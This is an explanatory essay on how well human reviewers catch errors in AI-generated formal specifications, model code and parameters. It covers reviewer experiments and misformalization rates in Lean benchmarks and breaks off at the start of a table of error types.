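# How reliably human reviewers find errors in machine-generated formal statements, model code and fitted parameters

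## What does a human reviewer have to check after the machine has finished?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Its users describe the system and the property in a language with exact rules, and a program called a checker confirms, step by step, that a proposed proof establishes the property. Engineers apply the method to operating-system kernels and aircraft controllers, and mathematicians apply it to theorems. Mathematicians now do much of this work in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a language for formal proofs with a checker attached. They draw on Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community maintains. Lean's checker is called the kernel.

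Language models have made it practical to automate formal work that people used to do by hand. Scientists or engineers choose what to model and say in ordinary words what should hold. An AI system turns those words into a formal statement, which is a theorem or property in a logical language. It also writes the model code, fits the model's parameters to measurements and searches for a proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. A human reviewer then has to check the formal statement, the model code and the parameter values. Each of these is a formal artifact, a text with an exact machine-readable meaning, and the reviewer has to decide whether that meaning is what the scientists or engineers intended.

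*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases an approach to AI safety on this arrangement. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which formally states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a quantitative guarantee, in the strongest case a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper ranks ways of producing each part by how much safety they would give. On its 0 to 5 scale for world models, Level 3 consists of causal models that machine learning may have helped to generate and that human domain experts have "fully audited". On its 0 to 7 scale for specifications, Level 5 consists of parts that AI synthesises and humans audit. Nobody has to read the proof itself, because a few hundred lines of human-written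 code can check it, and people need only understand that code. People still have to check the world model and the specification, and researchers dispute whether a safety guarantee can rest on that review.

The same shift appears in the plans of ARIA, a British research-funding agency. One of its programmes first set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with frontier AI helping domain experts to build the models. The programme has since moved from that aim towards tools for formal verification at scale. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that as machines do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully.

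Systems engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people wanted. NASA's systems engineering handbook frames these as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Course slides at UC Irvine use nearly the same wording, taking their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm. A checker automates verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and validation means checking whether those assumptions hold.

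### A water tank with three possible mistakes

Take a cylindrical tank. Water flows in at a rate q and drains out at a rate kh, proportional to the level h. Dividing the net inflow by the base area A gives the speed at which the level changes:

dh/dt = (q − kh)/A

The operator wants the level to stay below 4 metres at all times. Suppose the tank is 1 metre across, so that A = π/4 ≈ 0.785 m², and that k is 1 m²/min. The level stands at 2 metres when the inflow jumps from 2 to 6 m³/min, stays there for 36 seconds and drops back. During the surge, with t in minutes,

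h(t) = 6 − 4e^(−t/A)

The level peaks when the surge ends, at t = 0.6, and the peak is below 4 metres exactly when 0.6/A is less than ln 2 ≈ 0.693. For this tank 0.6/A is 0.764, so the water reaches 4.14 metres and the requirement fails. If all the artifacts are correct, there is no proof for the checker to accept. Any one of the following mistakes makes such a proof possible.

The reviewer has to check that the **formal statement** is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the informal claim it stands for. A statement that the formal language accepts but that is not faithful is a misformalization. The operator's requirement is "for every t, h(t) < 4", but the machine writes "for every t, if the alarm is on at t, then h(t) < 4". A float drives the alarm, and the float's travel ends at 3.9 metres, so the alarm sounds only when the level is between, say, 3.5 and 3.9 metres. The machine's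 statement is therefore true and can be proved in a line or two, yet the water can pass 4 metres without the alarm sounding. If the model contained no way for the alarm to come on at all, the statement would also be vacuous, meaning true only because its hypotheses can never all hold.

The code divides by the tank's diameter, 1, instead of its area, 0.785. The modelled tank therefore has a 27% larger cross-section than the real one and fills more slowly. Now 0.6/1 is below 0.693, the modelled level peaks at 3.80 metres, and the proof succeeds. The units no longer match, but the program gives no warning because it works with bare numbers. Whether this mistake is dangerous depends on the tank's diameter. Above 4/π metres, about 1.27, the area in square metres is a larger number than the diameter in metres, so the modelled tank fills too fast and the mistake makes the result conservative.

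The fit returns the wrong parameter, k = 1.2 instead of 1, perhaps because someone left a second valve slightly open during the week of the measurements. The solution becomes 5 − 3e^(−1.2t/A), which again peaks at 3.80 metres. New measurements would expose this error, but for some parameters the available data cannot determine the value.

The checker correctly certifies that the model code M, with parameter values θ, satisfies the formal statement φ, but it takes all three as given. To conclude that the real tank meets the operator's requirement, one must also know that φ implies the requirement, that M matches the tank's dynamics, and that θ matches the tank's actual values. The proof establishes none of this. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), in its account of Lean problem sets, calls the kernel's check the "trust boundary", meaning that everything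 on either side of it needs some other kind of assurance. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for reviewing Lean statements, also leaves the question of intended meaning to human reviewers.

The errors that reach a reviewer along with a successful proof are likely to lean towards the dangerous kind, which weaken the statement or make the system look better than it is. These errors make the proof easier, and once it succeeds, nobody has a reason to look for them. A mistake that makes the statement too strong, or makes the modelled tank fill too quickly, tends to block the proof, which prompts someone to look for the cause.

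### Counting what the reviewer catches

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 artifacts, of which 20 contain an error (one each, to keep the counting simple). The figures are invented.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact has an error | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Artifact is correct | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, here 14 of 20, or 70%. A false alarm is a correct artifact that the reviewer calls wrong; there are 8, a tenth of the correct artifacts. The 6 errors the reviewer missed are residual errors, and they make up 7.7% of the 78 accepted artifacts. That percentage matters most to anyone relying on the accepted artifacts. The risk is greater for a system like the tank, which needs a statement, a program and a set of parameters. If each has an independent 7.7% chance of containing a residual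 error, about one finished model in five has at least one.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these numbers. This reviewer judges 86 of the 100 artifacts correctly, but someone who approved everything would score 80 and catch no errors. The share of artifacts that are wrong also matters. If only 2 in 100 were wrong, the same reviewer would be expected to catch 1.4 errors and raise 9.8 false alarms, so most objections would be mistaken even though the reviewer is no worse than before. The error rate after review is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers perform unless one also knows how many errors they started with.

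### Finding out what reviewers missed

The table assumes that somebody knows which 20 artifacts are wrong, but outside an experiment nobody does. Reviewers can check code against its specification, but they can check the specification only against what somebody intended. Lahiri (2026) concluded in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness. Researchers have four ways to work around this problem.

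Experimenters can plant the errors themselves, so that they know exactly how many there are and can calculate the detection rate. They can also choose which kinds of mistake to test. Che and colleagues included 57 synthetic statements in the trial of their tool, with a known kind of fault in every unfaithful one, and could therefore report that the tool found three of the four vacuous statements. The weakness of this method is that planted errors may be unrealistic. Lahiri raised this problem for a related technique, which alters the correct outputs of a test to see whether a specification rejects them. The alterations have to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, which is hard to arrange. A reviewer who is good at spotting a flipped inequality may still be poor at spotting the alarm clause in the tank's specification.

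Errors that reviewers missed can also be counted from the fixes made after publication, as users run into them. FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems in Lean, held 3,604 formal statements on 2 October 2026 and had by then merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, according to Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Dividing the two numbers does not give the share of statements that were wrong, since a statement may need more than one fix. Provided each fix repairs a real error, the count is a lower bound on the number of errors, because it omits those that nobody has noticed yet. How close it comes to the true number depends on how heavily people have used the material. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 was weaker than the question Erdős had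 meant to ask, and that the discrepancy went undetected until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof.

Counts of this kind also overstate the reviewers' detection rate. In the invented example, if later use reveals only 3 of the 6 errors the reviewers missed, the rate appears to be 14 out of 17, or 82%, when it is actually 70%.

A second independent check shows sooner what a reviewer missed. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements, by hand, of the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, and gave each one an in-depth manual review. They then ran three AI audits on each file, using two different models, and reviewed the findings. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In another 7 cases, the error was in the published theorem, which was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The count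 of 11 is again a minimum, because it excludes any errors that both the mathematicians and the models missed.

Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automated test for completeness showed that an empty list always satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the common elements. Changing an "implies" to an "if and only if" fixes this. Across the whole set, the automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labelling had missed.

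When two checks are independent, the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate the total number of errors. If one reader finds 14 errors and another finds 10, with 7 in common, then the second reader caught half of the errors the first found, and presumably half of all errors, so the estimated total is 20. But two readers with the same training tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

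The strongest evidence that a formal statement is wrong comes from the checker itself. A proof that the statement is false, or that its hypotheses contradict each other, establishes an error without relying on expert judgment, unless the informal claim has the same flaw. Che and colleagues searched for such proofs on 1,527 Lean statements already labeled for faithfulness. Counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses flagged 47 statements, and the labels disagreed with only two of the flags, a precision of 0.96. Those two look like labeling errors, because both statements are false at n = 0, a case that the reference version of the exercise excludes. A looser criterion, which also counted unnecessary hypotheses, flagged 85 statements and was wrong on ten, a precision of 0.88.

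These flags, however, picked up only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but, as Che and colleagues put it, "about the wrong thing". They had a quantifier out of place or a variable ranging over the wrong domain, which only a comparison with the informal text could reveal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the same limit. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings across 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, but only 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous. The tank's alarm clause would get no certificate, because it is a true statement about the tank. Nobody can refute a line of model code or a fitted value of k this way either, because neither makes a claim on its own. The evidence for those has to come from planted errors, a second team that rebuilds the model from scratch, or new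 measurements of the tank.

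## Can people tell whether a formal specification guarantees what was intended?

Engineers often write requirements about behaviour over time, like the tank's, in a temporal logic. Temporal logics add operators for time to ordinary logic. The two most common are G ("globally", read as "always") and F ("finally", read as "eventually"). For the tank,

G(h < 4)

means that the level is below 4 metres now and at every later moment, while

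F(h < 2)

means that the level is below 2 metres at some moment, now or later. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a sequence of steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) deals with measured quantities such as h, and it lets the writer attach a time window: F[0,10](h < 2) means that the level is below 2 metres at some moment in the next ten minutes. The operators can also be nested, and their order matters. G(F(h < 2)) means that the level keeps coming back below 2 metres, whereas F(G(h < 2)) means that from some moment on it stays there.

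Reviewers must do more than translate such formulas correctly. Suppose the operator still wants the level to stay below 4 metres, and the machine proposes F[0,10](h < 2) as the specification. A reviewer can easily picture a run in which the water falls steadily from 3 metres to 1.5, which satisfies both the formula and the operator's requirement. But the formula also allows a run in which the water climbs to 4.5 metres and then drains away. That run is enough to show that the specification doesn't guarantee the requirement, because a guarantee means that every allowed run meets it. A reviewer therefore can't confirm a guarantee by finding a few good runs.

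### The capture-the-flag experiment

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) is the most direct test of this skill. The study recruited 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and from formal-methods research groups. Participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, read an explanation of STL notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification that limited the blue team's possible plans. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red agents.

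Participants chose one of three answers for each specification: valid, meaning every plan that satisfied it won the game; invalid because no plan could satisfy it; or invalid because it allowed a plan that lost. The specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking at random among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%.

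Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. This is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety review, because reviewers approve specifications that permit accidents. The scoring may overstate the problem a little, because participants who answered "no plan can satisfy this" about a specification that allowed a loss were marked wrong even though they had rejected it.

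The results give little evidence that unfamiliar symbols caused the participants' errors. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text with every symbol replaced by words, and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, at least within the narrow range the experiment covered.

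Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found it. A person who did this would be right about every valid specification and wrong about every specification that allows both wins and losses, which matches the pattern of mistakes. A preference for answering yes would also fit this pattern, so accuracy scores alone cannot separate the two explanations. Siu and colleagues also point to older psychological work in which people took longer to process negative information than positive.

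### Making people show their work

If reviewers stop at the first good example, making them construct more examples might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 adults. Each judged ten specifications in a similar game, where the blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid.

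A control group answered without drawing anything. The other participants first had to draw paths for the agent on the grid that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" and one losing path to answer "invalid". Some got no feedback on their paths, while for others the software rejected every path that broke the specification.

The controls scored 62%, those who drew without feedback 66%, and those who drew with feedback 67%. All three groups beat random guessing, but their scores did not differ significantly, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The experiment was too small to settle whether drawing helps. Each group had about 15 people after eight who had given up were excluded, and scores varied enough that the 5-point gain from drawing with feedback has a margin of error of about 11 points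 either way.

Among people who drew paths without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. Paths that satisfied the specification accompanied correct answers more often than wrong ones when the specification was valid, but wrong answers more often than correct ones when it was invalid. People who wrongly approved a specification had often understood its constraints well enough to draw paths it allowed. Those paths won, and people took the wins as grounds for approval. The instructions encouraged this, since they required three wins before answering "valid". Some of the people who correctly rejected a specification must have drawn a losing path that it actually ruled out, so they were right without having found a real fault.

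At least one participant imagined that the robot was trying to get tagged and asked whether the specification would allow it. This amounts to searching for a bad run, which is a good strategy for this task.

Hurley and colleagues did not find that accuracy depended on whether the specification was valid, so the lopsided errors that suggested an affirmation bias in the 2023 experiment did not reappear. The new answer format, the different specifications or the small number of participants could explain this, but the bias needs support from other studies.

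It is tempting to read the two averages, 45% in 2023 and 65% in 2024, as progress. They are not comparable. Guessing earns 33% with three possible answers and 50% with two. Suppose, very roughly, that participants knew the answer in a share k of the cases and otherwise picked evenly among n answers. Their accuracy would then be

k + (1 − k)/n

which puts k at about 18% in the earlier experiment and 30% in the later one. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The real guesses were not even, of course, and the experiments differed in other ways. The later one used longer specifications, of 43 to 97 symbols, and a third as many cases per person, and it left out people who had given up.

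### Knowing what a formula says

Some of the wrong answers may come from a more basic problem, misreading the logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a research talk whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested several classes of students on a logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods.

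Students translating short LTL formulas into English got 23% wrong in one class and 24% in another, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into LTL was much harder, with error rates of 47% in both classes and 28% among the researchers. Reviewers of machine-written specifications mostly need the easier skill of reading formulas, since the machine writes them. But these formulas were far simpler than a working specification, and the test covered only what they meant.

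Some of the misreadings would hide the errors that a reviewer has to catch. A formula with no time operator describes only the present moment, but several participants, including researchers, read "if the red light is on, it is on three steps later" as a rule that always applies. A reader with this habit would approve "h < 4" as the tank's specification, although without the G it only requires the level to be below 4 metres at the start. In LTL, "x until y" also requires y to happen eventually, which half of one class and 9 of the 11 students in another missed.

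The researchers also made mistakes of a subtler kind. One of the prompts asked for a formula saying that a red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was

F(Red and X(G(not Red)))

where X means "in the next state". This formula requires a moment when the light is on and after which it never comes on again, but the light may flash any number of times before that. Four answers from the researchers rested on the same assumption, that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. Greenman and colleagues found it in a published robotics paper as well.

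Participants also judged whether a particular sequence of light states satisfied a formula, and Siu and colleagues later reanalysed those answers. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong, except in one round of the study on sequences that violated the formula. This is thin evidence that they found violations harder to recognise than matches. If they did, the affirmation bias cannot be explained entirely by people stopping at the first satisfying case, because participants had only one sequence to consider.

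Experiments on Z, an older specification notation based on set theory, suggest something similar. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested whether people make the same systematic errors with "if", "not" and "or" when reasoning about Z as they do in everyday language. The results suggested that their reasoning depended partly on grammatical features of the specification, such as whether its terms were positive or negative and whether it described something concrete. Siu and colleagues, summarising this work by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, report that computer scientists trained in Z treated cases as relevant because their wording matched a rule, even where the rule did not apply. They also report that participants relied on real-world knowledge when a specification mentioned real things, and showed the same bias towards affirming a specification.

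In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) obtained better results with Z from students taking a course on specification and verification. According to Siu and colleagues, the students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. The symbol task, which had the highest score, was also the least demanding, since recognising a symbol is mostly recall.

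*An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested how well people understand a language for writing specifications in English. Its sentences follow fixed patterns, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", and each pattern has an exact meaning in logic. The participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, judged whether each of 68 timing diagrams satisfied a given sentence. People who had never used the language got 75% right, and people with some training in it got 79%, a difference that was not significant.

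These averages combine very easy questions with very misleading ones, and the survey deliberately included many awkward cases. Nearly everyone understood "it is always the case that R holds", but at most 17% answered correctly about "once R becomes satisfied" when R was already true at the start of the diagram. The language requires a change from false to true that is visible in the diagram, and most participants seem to have assumed that the change had happened just before the diagram began. About half answered incorrectly when a cause and its effect occurred at the same instant, which "after at most 1 second" allows. When S was true without R, 36% thought that "if R holds, then S holds as well" was violated.

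English wording is particularly risky here because a sentence can read naturally even when its formal meaning differs from its ordinary one. This may partly explain why the English format did not raise accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for people with no training in logic, who used an interface to build queries about a software agent's behaviour. The system expressed these queries in a restricted form of LTL. Participants generally understood the queries and the output, and improved with practice, although some struggled with constraints on what may happen between a start and an end state. However, their task was to match a query to a description, not to decide whether the query guaranteed anything.

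### Specifications for program code

Program specifications are closer to what AI systems now produce in quantity. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions with a description of what each should do. For each function, a language model had written a postcondition (a condition that the function's result must meet), and the programmer had to decide whether it was correct.

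Participants detected 49% of the incorrect postconditions and raised false alarms on 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and was no lower when they were wrong. They took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted an error and 97 seconds when they missed one.

At these rates, if the programmers reviewed the 100 artifacts in the invented example, 20 of them wrong, they would accept about 59 correct artifacts and 10 incorrect ones. Their review would reduce the error rate from 20% of all artifacts to nearly 15% of those accepted, but they would also reject about 21 correct artifacts.

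The gap was widest for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. The incorrect postcondition kept duplicates, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it judged it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

Even the correct version can accept a wrong result. It requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of duplicates. An empty list always satisfies this, as it did Lahiri's Dafny specification. Kaufman and Murali still count the postcondition as correct because it never rejects a right result. Participants separately rated completeness, which is whether a postcondition also rules out wrong results. The 49% detection rate therefore applies to postconditions that reject some right results. The experiment provides only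 limited evidence about the more dangerous errors, which make a specification too weak. Participants' completeness ratings rose with an independent measure of how many bugs each correct postcondition could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18.

Plain-language comments describing the postcondition, even accurate ones, brought no significant improvement over having no comment. Participants did worse with comments that left out part of what the postcondition required than with accurate ones, and the incomplete comments made them more confident than they were with no comment. This matters for reviewers of machine-written specifications because language models routinely supply plain-language comments, and a reviewer may be inclined to read the comment instead of the code.

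In a follow-up, ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on 50 judgements. When they decided that a postcondition was wrong, they had usually worked through an example on which it failed. But in 14 of those 18 cases, they did so to confirm an existing suspicion. They seldom looked for a failing example when the postcondition seemed fine. Siu and colleagues suspected a similar habit in the grid game, and it would cause people to miss errors that look plausible.

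Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) or JML (a specification language for Java). Recent user studies have measured other things. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well machine-written specifications captured what a program was meant to do. Such ratings are weak evidence of correctness when people are equally confident about right and wrong specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote Dafny specifications with and without a tool, which tested writing rather than review. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan for a closer test. Software engineers would answer questions about specifications in Lean and in CTT, the logic of older provers such as Nuprl, and one specification would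 contain a deliberately wrong clause. Results are not yet available.

### Would experts do better?

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in formal methods, though a reviewer of a safety-critical specification presumably would be. The evidence on how much expertise helps is mixed.

In the capture-the-flag experiment, people who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher. The rank correlation was 0.279, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in how people ranked. The 13 of 62 participants who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The less familiar participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. An expert's assurance that a specification is fine may therefore be less informative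 than the expert's record of finding faults, though 13 people are too few to establish this.

Findings on whether experience helps are mixed. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience with programming or with writing assertions improved accuracy. However, the researchers who took part in Greenman's study made fewer errors than the students, and Vinter found that years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In the study of English patterns, experience with formal logic correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.647), but experience in requirements engineering did not correlate significantly with it.

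That last study also shows that training in logic corrects errors about logic, such as the meaning of "if", but helps much less when a reader has to guess a convention that the language's designers chose. Of the participants with some training in logic, 73% understood that S may be true without R, compared with 17% of those with little or none (a group of only six people). The trained participants did about as badly as everyone else on the phrase "once R becomes satisfied", with 13% to 20% correct.

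The experiments could underestimate how well professionals review specifications. Participants typically spent a couple of minutes on each specification, while an engineer might spend days. They worked alone on unfamiliar and rather artificial tasks. None had written the requirement or knew the system, and only some of Hurley's participants had an analysis tool, a path checker. In the grid games, participants risked losing a few dollars. A professional who approves a faulty specification might lose much more, and so might read more suspiciously.

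Other features of the experiments made the task easier than real review. The specifications were tiny, and the opponents in the games did not move. The intended outcome was clear, whereas stakeholders in real projects are often vague about what they want. Half of the specifications in the 2023 experiment, and about half of the postconditions, were wrong, so participants saw errors often enough to stay alert. In addition, no checker had already reported success. Such a report could make reviewers even less careful through automation bias.

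Better evidence about experts will be hard to get. *Empirical Formal Methods* (ter Beek and Ferrari, 2022) explains that specialists tend to know one family of methods, or even one tool, so researchers struggle to find enough people with comparable skills. It recommends experiments on small, teachable topics, such as a single temporal logic. These experiments are more feasible, but their participants are mostly students.

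Researchers may also have been looking for the wrong kind of expert. Siu and colleagues note that training in formal methods includes little practice in checking specifications by hand, and suspect that familiarity with breaking rules may be more useful than familiarity with writing them. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work largely involves finding cases that obey the rules but defeat their purpose.

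## How many wrong statements survive review by experts in formal mathematics?

Controlled experiments on experts may be scarce, but there is a public record of experts' actual mistakes in formal mathematics. Specialists have written or vetted thousands of Lean statements and put them online, where other people and AI systems have rechecked them. The errors they found give a baseline for judging machine-written statements.

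The best-documented case is AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 theorem statements that Browning and colleagues wrote by hand over ten months. Their reviewers knew Lean and, between them, a range of mathematical fields. They checked each statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, misreadings and departures from the paper. Two auditing models then received each paper with its Lean file and instructions to find subtle errors, including errors in the definitions the statement relies on. These instructions encouraged them to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs. The models found 11 misformalizations and 7 papers with missing assumptions, but nothing else of mathematical significance.

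Eleven of 50 is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%. That interval assumes a representative sample, but the 50 statements came mostly from the easiest papers. The team rated 207 papers that the journal had published since 2020 from 1 to 5 by how hard their main statements would be to formalize, and began with the easiest. Thirty-six of the 50 statements come from level 1, where Mathlib already contains every definition the statement needs, and none come from levels 4 and 5. Writing new definitions creates more opportunities for error, so the rate for the harder papers could well be higher.

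The 22% is the share of statements found to be wrong after expert review. Calculating the share of errors that reviewers detected would also require the number they caught, which Browning and colleagues don't report. The reviewers would have found half of the faulty statements if they had already corrected 11 others, and four-fifths if they had corrected 44. These figures would be upper limits, because the models may have missed errors too. The overlap between the two models' findings might have indicated how many, but the paper gives only their combined result.

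An appendix lists ten mistakes in the published papers themselves, spread across nine papers, and marks two of the mistakes, in different papers, as caught by human reviewers. The remaining seven papers match the number that the audits account for. On this reading, reviewers caught the problem in two of the nine papers, a rough detection rate of 22%, with an interval of about 6% to 55%. One of the two mistakes was hard to overlook, because the paper defined a constant as the least number in a set with no lower bound, where the author evidently meant the greatest. In the other, the theorem needed its sets to be measurable (roughly, regular enough to have a well-defined size), which the team confirmed with the author.

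Most of the errors the reviewers missed involve an extreme case. A theorem about random polynomials is false for polynomials of degree 2, an inequality may fail when a quantity T equals 1, and another theorem needs a set to be nonempty. Mathematicians assume such conditions without thinking. A reviewer who compares the Lean text with the paper will find that they agree, because the paper omits the condition too.

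Before releasing the set, Browning and colleagues corrected every problem the audits had found. By 2 October 2026, nobody had reported another misformalization, and various groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those proofs rule out many of the errors that make a statement too strong, but not errors that make it too weak.

### Larger collections

Two papers report different numbers of corrections to FormalConjectures, the public Lean collection. Browning and colleagues give the 511 merged fixes and 3,604 statements mentioned earlier. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), the collection's own account, gives 291 corrected misformalizations and 7,559 statements, of which 2,752 are tests and general-purpose lemmas. The ratio of fixes to statements, which is not an error rate, is 14% using the first paper's numbers and 4% using the second's.

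Firsching and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 statements from an early release, excluding open problems. Using later fixes, manual checks and checks by language models, they found that 14 statements were unfaithful. They treat 14% as a lower bound; sampling error alone gives an interval of about 9% to 22%. The sample included 34 test statements, which are sanity checks that nearly always come with a proof, so the rate among the research problems may be higher.

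People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution to the collection. Core Mathlib maintainers and outside experts also audited the initial problems before the first public release. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent submissions involve AI tools, and reviewers increasingly use language models too. The 14% therefore remained after expert review, though some of the work reviewed was not purely human.

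Of the 14 errors, seven changed the meaning slightly but left a valid problem at least as hard as the intended one, four made the statement unprovable, and three made it weaker than intended. A prover that succeeded on every provable statement would have exposed only the four unprovable ones, leaving 10 unfaithful statements among the other 96.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, re-examined all 488 problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems long used to test AI provers. They found 16 formal statements, about 3%, that are unprovable as written. They classed another 88 as simplified and 81 as "excessively simplified". The total is 185 statements, or 38%, close to the approximately 40% they report as having an error.

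Many mathematicians would not count some of these as errors. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version names the points (a, b) and (c, d), states that both lie on the curve and the line and that a ≠ c, and asks for a proof that the distance between them is √10. This states the problem faithfully, but Ospanov and colleagues class it as excessively simplified because it sets up the coordinates for the prover. Their replacement describes the curve and the line as sets of points in the plane. Their standard suits a competition, where setting up the problem is part of the work. A reviewer checking only whether a statement has the right meaning would accept both versions.

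The simplifications affected provers' scores. On the 36 excessively simplified problems in the validation half of miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 81% of the original, simplified statements and 47% of the restored ones. The restored statements are harder partly because they are formulated more awkwardly and partly because they include parts of the problem that the originals left out.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, reported a third figure for miniF2F, with semantic errors in 16.4% of its statements, and found such errors in 38.5% of statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises. They checked 859 human-written statements from the two sets. Two annotators independently compared each statement with the original problem, and a third, more senior annotator made the final judgement. All six members of the annotation team were doctoral candidates doing research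 on Lean or formalization.

The miniF2F figure includes Lean statements that the annotators marked incorrect for supplying the answer the problem asked for. This rule makes sense for testing whether a machine can solve the problem, but such a statement can still be true and exactly match the problem with its answer filled in. The error rate for miniF2F is therefore 3%, 16% or 38%, depending on the standard. Chen and colleagues don't describe what review the statements had before publication, so their figures are better evidence of how often people write wrong statements than of how often reviewers miss them.

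Even this careful procedure could leave a fault unrecorded. One ProofNet exercise takes a complex number a that is a root of

x⁵ + √2x³ + √5x² + √7x + √11

and asks for a proof that a is also a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients and degree at most 80. The Lean version has 11 in place of √11 and requires the degree to be less than 80. The annotators' comments mention both discrepancies. They do not mention that the Lean version makes a a real number, which excludes all but one of the polynomial's roots.

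The two recorded mistakes also interact, because leaving out √11 may have made the mistake in the bound harder to notice. The exercise allows exactly 80, but the formal statement says "less than 80". The limit of 80 comes from multiplying the degree of the polynomial, 5, by 2 for each of the four square roots. Without √11, only three square roots are left and the limit falls to 40, so the strict bound holds.

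The automatic checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced the largest count of all, 4,833 findings, but the number of wrong statements could be lower or higher. A flaw that persists across released versions of a benchmark can be counted several times, and one statement can have several findings. Only about 8% of the findings come with a mechanical certificate, and a person still has to judge the others. The checkers may also miss some unfaithful statements.

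### What gets past the reviewers

Firsching and colleagues sorted their 291 corrected misformalizations into six types:

| Type | What went wrong | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer meant | 9 |
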